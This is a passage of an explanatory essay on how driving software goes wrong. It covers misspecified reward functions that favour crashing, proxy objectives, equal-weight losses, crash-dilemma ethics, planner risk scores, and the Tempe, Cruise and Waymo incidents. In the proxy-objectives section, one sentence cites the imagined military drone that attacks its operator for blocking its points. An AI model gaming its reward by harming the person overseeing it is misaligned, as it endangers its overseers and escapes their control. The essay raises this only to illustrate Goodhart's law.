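Of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check this way, seven gave a higher score to the crash than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. These were research projects, one of them set in a racing video game, so the figures don't describe the cars that companies have put on the road. A light penalty also has a practical use, because a system that loses too many points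 for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Proxy objectives

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes usually encourages steady driving, but also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. The harder training optimises such a proxy, the more likely it is to find cases where the proxy conflicts with the real goal. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The imagined military drone that attacks its operator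 because he keeps it from scoring points is another example of this conflict.

Leaving a harm out of the objective also affects the trade-off, because that harm then gets no weight. A reward function that counts progress but not the passengers' comfort doesn't penalize rough braking. Similarly, a loss table for the plant room with no entry for an occupied room gives the technician's life no weight, though the table's author may simply have forgotten to include one.

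*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that none of the standards it considered, including the ISO standard on the safety of the intended functionality, defines safety in a form that a designer could build into a driving objective. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This may work on the roads where they tested the car, but designers can do it without examining how much progress offsets a crash in the reward.

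### Why equal weights hide unequal harms

The same problem can arise in ordinary supervised learning, where nobody designs a reward. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that standard loss functions weight every example equally. Such a function treats classifying a person as road the same as classifying a bus as a truck, although the first mistake is far more dangerous.

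Two hypothetical programs for the plant room each make 100 errors on 10,000 video clips. The extra loss from an error is how much worse it is than the right response, using the figures from the worked example.

| Error | Extra loss per error | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless release, empty room | 1 | 90 | 60 |
| Missed fire, empty room | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Needless release, occupied room | 100 | 0 | 30 |
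| Total extra loss | | 180 | 3,150 |

Both programs are 99 percent accurate, but Program B's errors do more than 17 times as much harm. This difference may not appear in the training loss or the accuracy score.

Weighting all errors equally in training would do no damage if the program learned every probability perfectly, because the designer could account for the harm each error causes afterwards. In practice, a program has limited capacity and sees few examples of rare situations, so training mostly improves its performance on common ones. The labels can make its performance on rare situations worse. A clip of a fire is labelled "fire" whether or not someone is in the room, so a network can score perfectly without learning to detect people.

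A common remedy is to change the mix or weight of the training examples. Elkan shows that a designer can make a program with a built-in threshold of 0.5 act at 0.10 instead by counting each clip without a fire as one ninth of a clip (0.10/0.90). But he gives reason to doubt that this has much effect on some standard learning methods, and recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the losses in a separate calculation. Reweighting the clips also would not help the technician, because both rooms would still have the same threshold.

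### The objection that only recognition faults are shortcuts

One could object that calling a wrong threshold or a badly chosen reward a "shortcut" stretches the word, since these are design errors, which engineers made long before machine learning.

The objection is largely right about the objective. If the reward function favours crashing over parking, a car that learns to crash has learned what the designers specified, though not what they wanted. A proxy such as this reward function does resemble a shortcut, because it matches the real goal in familiar conditions and departs from it elsewhere. But a shortcut can arise even when all the labels are right, whereas here the scoring itself is wrong. More varied training examples may remove a shortcut, but they will only teach this fault more thoroughly if the same reward function scores them.

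If an engineer sets a system to release gas at a 10 percent probability of fire and forgets that people enter the room, the error has nothing to do with learning. But a network could learn the same threshold from recordings of human operators that all show empty rooms. It could pass every test on similar recordings and then release gas on a technician. By the behavioural definition, that rule is a shortcut, even if the network estimates the probability of fire perfectly.

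The wrong release looks the same in all these cases, so the engineer has to find the fault before choosing a remedy. If the probability is wrong, the network needs footage in which the coincidence doesn't hold, such as welding without a fire and smouldering without flicker. If the program responds wrongly to a correct probability, the engineer can take the decision away from the network and calculate it from the loss table, with a separate input for whether the room is occupied. That calculation depends on the table being accurate and complete. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether their small models could tell when a problem left out one or both costs. Without reasoning or further training, the models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training for this task, five of the six did so in at least 93 percent.

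To fix a faulty objective, the designers must change the losses or the reward. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), adding risk to the reward of a driving program cut its collision rate from 42.5 to 35.5 percent at one traffic density. But designers can't learn from footage how many needless releases are worth one missed fire. Someone has to choose that number, and the owner of the plant room and the technician who works there may well disagree on it.

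## Crash choices in self-driving cars

The loss table for the plant room has only a few entries. Designers of self-driving cars face a longer list of trade-offs because a car on a city street can hurt many people in many ways. The crash dilemma, in which every path open to the car hits someone, has drawn the most public attention.

Suppose the man with the handcart steps out when the car is too close to stop. If the car stays in its lane, it hits him. If it swerves left, it hits a cyclist, and if it swerves right, it hits a parked van hard enough to kill the car's passenger. Braking makes all three collisions slower but prevents none of them. The case is based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

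### What the public prefers

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked the public to settle such cases. Its website showed a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident with two possible outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. One outcome killed a group of one to five characters and spared another group, and the other outcome did the reverse. The 20 characters included a baby, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

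Visitors judged 13 cases per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve were two tests each of gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. In every case, the website also chose at random whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, whether one group was inside the car, and which group would survive if the car did nothing. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over the other features.

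"The Moral Machine experiment" collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than for old ones, so in a straight choice between the two, participants spared the young about three times in four. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course were weak.

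The researchers then sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster of mostly Latin American countries. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

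The visitors were volunteers, so they may not represent their countries, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as decisive. For the question of shortcuts, it matters more that the website labelled every character correctly and made every outcome certain, which the researchers call technologically unrealistic. A car's software has to work out from its sensors whether the shape ahead is a person.

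### The German rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members included lawyers, engineers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop, drew up 20 rules for the German transport ministry. It first asked manufacturers to prevent dilemmas, for example by restricting cars to surroundings they can manage, improving their brakes and making them drive defensively.

The commission's rules require a car to put human life above animals and property when harm is unavoidable. The commission admits that this rule can go wrong, since damage to property might include an oil spill from a road tanker, but adopted it as the most practical one available. It also prohibits choosing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Ignoring age conflicts with the public preference for sparing the young, and Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the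 first time a car sacrifices a child in a dilemma.

The commission found it harder to decide how much the number of victims should matter. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It reasons that nobody knows who the victims will be when programmers write the software, so a program that lowers every road user's risk equally was in the interest even of the person it later kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone beforehand but harms a few. Once the potential victims are identifiable, the car may not sacrifice one of them to save several. The members could not agree on what the car should do if several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save.

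This distinction is hard to put into software. A program that minimises expected injuries will, in some crashes, steer towards one person to avoid three. The programmer wrote that rule before anyone knew who the four people would be, but the car applies it when all four are in view.

Under another of the commission's rules, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. This seems to rule out driving onto the pavement and hitting a bystander to save a passenger. The commission also holds that a choice between one human life and another depends so much on the situation that nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. That may be true, but the car will still do something, so the programmer has to choose what it does or leave that to training.

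### Whether such cases matter

Philosophers have disputed all three premises of the argument for studying crash dilemmas: that cars will sometimes have to choose between victims, that someone must decide beforehand how they will choose, and that judgments about simplified cases are a good guide to that decision.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that the trolley problem assumes too much certainty. The bystander knows exactly who will die on each track, whereas a car's designers have only probabilities, and choosing between risks may call for different principles from choosing between certain deaths. Geoff Keeling defends the thought experiments in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argues that they can isolate one morally relevant factor at a time, much as a laboratory experiment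 removes friction to study gravity, and that designers can recombine the factors afterwards.

Keeling's reply shows that simplified cases can be useful, but not that the verdicts still hold once uncertainty is added back. The German commission's reasoning suggests that they sometimes don't. The commission rejects sacrificing a known person to save several, but is willing to consider much the same policy when the victims are still unknown.

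The second objection is that dilemmas are too rare to deserve the attention, because a car seldom has enough control to choose whom to hit but too little to avoid hitting anyone. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) for studying mundane situations instead, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across traffic. Keeling answers that a thought experiment can test a moral principle even if the case never happens. Awad and colleagues add that it is very hard to estimate how often dilemmas occur, because drivers who die cannot report one and those who survive may not have noticed it. They think society needs an agreed rule however rare the cases are.

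Both sides can be right, because cars can need a rule for dilemmas without engineers needing to spend much effort on it. If one serious conflict in a thousand is a true dilemma, a perfect rule for dilemmas leaves the other 999 as dangerous as before. Ordinary cases also involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some risk from one person to another even though no crash is inevitable.

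Nyholm and Smids's other main objection is that the trolley problem leaves out blame and the law. It is about what one bystander should do in an instant, whereas companies and regulators have months to decide how a car should behave and may have to answer for the result. Himmelreich adds that people with different moral views have to share the roads, so choosing a policy is a political as well as a moral matter. Keeling responds that institutions still need moral reasons for the policy they choose. That seems correct, but it does not settle who should be liable. The German commission compares collision avoidance to an airbag. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything anyone could reasonably expect to minimise the risk.

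These objections apply even if the car correctly identifies everything around it. But even a perfect rule about whom to hit is useless if a shortcut has caused the car to classify one of the people as debris.

### What a planner computes

The motion planner is the part of the software that chooses where the car goes next. In a common design, it generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, predicts how nearby objects will move, scores every path and picks the best one. It repeats this many times a second, so it doesn't need a special routine for dilemmas, which are moments when every path scores badly.

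The score normally includes risk:

risk to a person on a path = probability of a collision × severity of the harm to that person.

The planner adds up these risks and balances the sum against progress, comfort and the traffic rules. Geisslinger and colleagues' *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) aims to distribute risk fairly among all road users. It points out that every motion planner distributes risk, whether or not its designers intended it.

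In this example, the man with the handcart is far enough ahead that the car may be able to stop. It can brake in its lane or swerve into the next one, where another car might hit it. Severity runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for certain death, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Severity for the passenger | 0.02 | 0.15 |
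| Severity for the other person | 0.50 (the man) | 0.15 (the other driver) |
| Total risk, man recognised | 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 |
| Total risk, man labelled as debris | 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 |

If the software recognises the man, swerving is about seven times safer than braking in lane. If it labels him as debris, the sum leaves out the severity of the harm to him, and braking in lane appears nearly four times safer than swerving. The car then brakes in its lane, where the true risk is 0.208, even though the planner compared the paths correctly on the information it received.

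A better design gives the planner the probability q that the object is a person, instead of a single label. Braking in lane then has a risk of 0.008 + 0.200q, which exceeds the risk of swerving once q is above 0.11. At q = 0.30, the planner would swerve even though the most likely label is still debris. This protects the man when q reflects real uncertainty, but not when a shortcut confidently puts q at 0.05 because the road has no stripes.

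The label can also affect the estimated probability of a collision. If the planner is designed to treat debris as stationary, it will predict that a man labeled as debris will stay between the parked vans, out of the car's path. The estimated probability of hitting him might then be 0.02 instead of 0.40, and the car might not slow down.

The ranking can also reverse when the software recognises everyone correctly. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes risk in motion planning as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself, and proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. In the example, the passenger's risk is 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 from braking in lane and 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 from swerving, so a planner that counted only the passenger would stay in lane and put the man at serious risk. Better recognition would not fix this,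 because the fault is in the planner's objective.

Fairness complicates the score further. A planner might minimise the total risk, the largest risk to any one person, or the inequality of risk between people, and these goals can favour different paths. Estimating severity can also conflict with the German rules, which prohibit distinguishing between people by age. Older people are more likely to die in a collision at a given speed, so a planner with a detailed injury model would steer away from them. A planner that ignored age would obey the rules but estimate the harm less accurately.

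### Tempe, 2018

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe shows how this sequence of labelling, prediction and planning can fail on a real road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her.

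| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
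| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels mattered more because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, and treated the object as new. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and could assign one labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" the goal of travelling along its lane. So although the car had measured the pedestrian walking across the road for several seconds, the software never predicted that she would keep walking.

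When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it was concerned about false alarms causing needless extreme manoeuvres. In the terms used for the plant room, the pause made false activations less common but missed demands more common. Uber relied on the human operator to catch the real emergencies, but she had been looking down, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. After the pause, the software still did not brake hard, because it reserved hard braking for collisions it could prevent entirely. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

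The pause was a serious design fault, but the seconds lost before it probably mattered more. The software also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within this limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, the collision speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. By contrast, the NTSB found that an attentive driver who saw the woman 3.9 seconds before impact could have stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds.

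A simpler system might also have done better. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real result might have been worse.

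The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical study behind the official account, describes what each part of the software did but not which parts were learned from training. The labels probably came at least partly from trained networks, the usual way to classify objects from camera and laser data. Deleting an object's history, treating "other" objects as stationary, pausing for one second and banning hard braking in unavoidable crashes all look like rules that engineers wrote. So the learned component may have started the sequence by producing unstable labels, but hand-written logic then used those labels to produce a fatal driving plan.

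The software also had a rule much like the invented shortcut with the painted stripes. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB describes this rule as part of the design, so finding it doesn't require looking inside a network. Like a shortcut, the rule worked only where people used the crosswalks. The test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside the crosswalks.

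Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the pause. The company told the NTSB that removing the pause had not increased false alarms at test speeds of up to 25 mph. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash, the newer software identified the woman as a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version also included other changes, so the simulation can't show how much each change contributed.

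### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it as it pulled over. She survived with severe injuries. The law firm Quinn Emanuel conducted the main investigation, which Cruise filed with the California regulator (Cruise, 2024), and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise commissioned both, so neither is as independent as a National Transportation Safety Board investigation.

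Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the first collision, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also concluded the car could not have predicted the accident. The sensors registered the Nissan hitting her, but the car slowed only slightly before it hit her too.

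The dragging had different causes. Fox Business reports that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the vehicle had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It therefore classified the impact as a side collision. Its response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane, but it should have made an emergency stop.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor knock, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The German rules require an automated vehicle to reach a "safe condition" by itself in an emergency, and call for a common definition of the term. In San Francisco, pulling over, which normally produces a safe condition, caused the injury. The car needed the abstraction "someone may be under the vehicle", which covers a pedestrian thrown by another car as well as a cyclist who has fallen in front of the bumper.

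A car with this abstraction could stay where it is without confirming that anyone was there. If dragging a person is 500 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1/500, or 0.2 percent. The car in the crash had been tracking a pedestrian just in front of it moments earlier and had then lost her, which should have put the chance far above that. But a response that depends only on the most likely type of collision ignores a small probability of something much worse.

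The division between learned and hand-written parts is less clear than in Tempe. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the public version of Exponent's 86-page analysis is redacted. The car very likely used trained networks to detect people, and these worked before the first impact. The car then lost track of the woman, which may have been a failure of learned perception, since training footage would rarely show a person partly under the car. The car's error about its own position suggests a fault in a different part of the software, which often relies on maps and geometry. Pulling over after a side collision looks like a rule written by an engineer. This evidence does not prove that the car relied on a shortcut.

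Neither car faced a dilemma like those in the Moral Machine. In Tempe, earlier braking would have spared the woman without endangering anyone else, and in San Francisco the car only had to stay still after the impact. Two crashes are too few to show how rare such dilemmas are, but in both, a rule about whose life to put first would have made no difference because the software had not detected that a person was in danger.

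## Errors of driverless cars on real roads

Single crashes like those in Tempe and San Francisco seldom show whether the software would repeat the mistake. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have made the same errors repeatedly. Since 2025, they have passed stopped school buses and driven into flooded or closed roads, sometimes after the company had issued a fix. Research on planners that learn by imitation suggests one way a car could drive well on most days and still make such errors.

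### Causal confusion

A planner can learn to drive from recordings of people driving. For each moment, it receives the car's sensor data and has to predict what the driver did. Causal confusion occurs when the planner links the driver's action to something that accompanies it instead of to its cause.

Suppose the recordings contain ten snapshots a second, each showing the road ahead and the car's own recent speed. In one minute, or 600 snapshots, a driver brakes three times for queues of traffic. The planner could learn to brake when there is a queue ahead, but drivers start braking at different distances, so this rule might correctly predict whether the driver is braking in only 97 percent of the snapshots. Training will favour a simpler rule, which is to brake if the car is already slowing down. That rule is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which happens six times, so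 it is right in 594 of the 600 snapshots, or 99 percent.

Testing on more recordings won't expose a planner that predicts braking only when the car is already slowing. When the recorded driver brakes for a queue, the planner gets only the first snapshot wrong. By the next one, the driver's braking has slowed the car, so the planner correctly predicts braking from then on. Researchers call this an open-loop test because the planner's answers don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, usually in a simulator. No human brakes first, so the car never starts to slow, the planner never brakes, and the car drives into the queue at full speed.

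Unusually, this shortcut fails as soon as the planner takes over from the human, even on the same street, whereas the painted stripes mislead a car only on a street without them.

### Experiments on driving models

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, consider causal confusion the main reason that imitation-trained planners do worse in closed-loop tests. They trace it partly to the recordings, in which drivers stray from the centre of the lane out of habit or because of the weather. A planner that has to copy every deviation may link it to something irrelevant. An earlier remedy randomly withheld the car's past motion during training so that the planner could not always rely on it.

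Huang and colleagues changed what the planner had to copy. Their system detects lanes and predicts how other road users will move. In training, the planner learned to pick the lane the human ended up in, to follow the detected centre of that lane where possible, and to keep clear of other road users' predicted positions. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, it had a driving score of 78.08 and succeeded in 48.64 percent of the tests. The researchers report that it beat a pure imitation version of the same network by a large margin.

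That supports their diagnosis, but cleaner training targets alone could also explain the improvement. The planner still failed more than half of the tests, and the overall score doesn't show why. Following the centre of a detected lane is also a proxy objective, and it could lead a car into a closed lane at roadworks if the lane is still there to detect.

A planner may even score well without using its cameras. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, cite studies in which driving models achieved competitive results using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. Some developers hope to prevent this by having a model that handles both images and language explain its reasoning before it acts. Oh and Lee tested one form of such explanation, counterfactual reasoning, in which the model states what would have happened without the cause of an accident.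 They trained each of five small models twice on videos of accidents and ordinary driving, once with these explanations and once without. Each model had to report whether there was an accident and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep its speed.

These are the percentages of correct answers, without and then with the explanations:

| Model | Clips with an accident | Clips without an accident | Clips where the car should stop | Clips where it should keep its speed |
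|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 47.5 → 60.3 | 64.4 → 50.6 | 20.4 → 26.2 | 78.0 → 67.2 |
| InternVL2-2B | 38.8 → 54.3 | 74.1 → 66.1 | 17.3 → 26.5 | 83.2 → 78.8 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 53.1 → 56.1 | 65.9 → 63.2 | 20.1 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 49.4 → 32.6 | 21.7 → 45.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 47.9 → 72.3 | 53.3 → 28.7 | 16.9 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 |

All five models recognised more accidents but also reported more that had not happened. In four of them, the gain on clips with accidents and the loss on clips without them were within about two percentage points of each other. This suggests a lower threshold for reporting accidents rather than a better understanding of the scene. VideoLLaMA2-7B was little better than guessing either way.

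Oh and Lee then hid objects in the videos. People changed their decisions only when the hidden object was the cause of the accident, whereas the models changed theirs about as often when it was irrelevant. This is more direct evidence of causal confusion than a driving score, because the researchers hid the cause and observed the effect on decisions. But these models have between one and seven billion adjustable numbers and none is used in driverless taxis, so the results are weak evidence of how often a commercial planner makes this mistake.

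### School buses

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had failed to stop for a school bus that was flashing its red lights or had its stop arm out. The incident happened in Georgia, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop in this situation because children may be crossing. About 2,000 cars had the software, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

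Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in when they recall a vehicle. The cars slowed down or stopped for the bus, but Waymo had also designed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A waiting car could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. This existing feature began to cause the error only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users.

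Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 cars, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios. NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 documented violations in Austin and whether its cars had stopped driving during school travel times, as the district wanted. In one Austin case, a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

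An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after every car had received the fix, had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and sent a question to an assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

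NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the fix had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents happened after the remedy. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. The Straits Times reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations could mean later changes worked, but citations depend on someone recording the violation, and schools are closed for part of the summer.

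### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. As Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The company recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it changed the maps and kept the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This reduced the cars' exposure to floods but did not make them stop at floodwater. NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had yet to supply a final remedy and required it to amend the report.

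About a month later, floodwater in Atlanta stranded one Waymo car and delayed a few others, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas.

Waymo's cars also entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, driving past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo reported these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), explaining that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

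A Waymo passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and lights and that police then chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo took its cars off freeways in four metropolitan areas and, on 8 June, decided to recall 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help. Every car had the update by 29 June.

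The errors recurred in the autumn. Waymo counted eight cars that entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The cars failed to recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November.

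California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News reports that the DMV cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, probably the three from 9 November. It also cited a car that tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) dates the police incident to 6 November. After the ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

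On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed lanes, for which the only remedy is an interim one of keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software had not retained the signal while the officer was out of sight, Tiền Phong reports. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault in early November, according to AutoSpies. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time it changed her label.

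### Whether the cars lack an abstraction

Floodwater, coned-off lanes and an officer's raised hand are all examples of one concept, "road closed to traffic". If Waymo's software lacks that concept, engineers could correct how the cars respond to one kind of closure, and the cars could still fail at the next kind. Waymo's problems over the year broadly fit this pattern.

The details fit the shortcut explanation less well. The car at the flood had detected the water. The car at the junction obeyed the officer while it could see him, and most of the cars at the school buses slowed or stopped before driving on. In these cases the software had recognised something relevant, so the failure came later, in what it remembered or how it responded. A missing abstraction could still explain the error at the flood, if the software had a category for water but didn't link deep water with closed roads.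 But the car could equally have had the right concept and too high a threshold for stopping.

The freeway closures are the best candidates for a missing abstraction, and several other explanations compete there.

The cars' maps may have been incomplete. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, and part of the remedy was better information about such closures. If the cars needed advance information about a closure, a missing map entry would explain the error. It would not explain why the cars needed more than the cones and signs, which are usually enough for a human driver who doesn't know about the roadworks.

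Detection range matters more on freeways than in town. A car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) and braking firmly at 4 metres per second squared needs 29²/(2 × 4) ≈ 105 metres to stop. If it recognises a line of cones only at 80 metres, it may still drive into them even if it interprets them correctly. Waymo's decision to make its cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone would help. But late detection does not explain why a car would continue at speed once it was inside the zone.

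A faulty rule or priority best explains the errors around school buses, since Waymo described a conflict between waiting and keeping out of the way. It may also explain some of the freeway errors. A car that gives too much weight to avoiding debris or a slow lorry could move into a lane it had correctly identified as closed. The fault would then be in the planner's objective, and training on more kinds of closure would not fix it.

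Waymo has also been driving more. It began freeway trips in California and Phoenix in November 2025 and later added Miami and Austin. Even if the cars handled each closure as well as before, they would make more errors because they would encounter more closures. The extra driving could explain a rise in the number of errors, but not why the cars made them.

Each of these explanations would lead to errors in different conditions. Incomplete maps should cause errors mainly at unlisted closures, and short detection range should cause them at high speed or where the view is poor. A faulty priority should cause errors when another hazard is nearby. If the abstraction is missing, the cars should fail at unfamiliar kinds of closure even with a complete map, a clear view and an otherwise empty road. Investigators could probably distinguish between these explanations using Waymo's recordings, but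 not from the public documents alone.

Waymo gave dates, the number of cars and a general description of each remedy in its reports on buses, floods and the first freeway recall. It left the cause field blank in all three, though it explained the school bus fault elsewhere on the form. Waymo did not state on the forms which parts of the software learned from examples or how many closures the cars handled correctly. It is also unclear from the freeway report whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and entered anyway.

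Eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes during a 37-day period. The error rate depends on how many closed freeway lanes the cars came to, and if that was only 800, they entered one in a hundred. Waymo said in May that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, Fox Business reports. At that rate, they would have passed through about 370,000 in the 37 days, or one error in roughly 46,000, but most of those zones were probably on ordinary streets and open to traffic.

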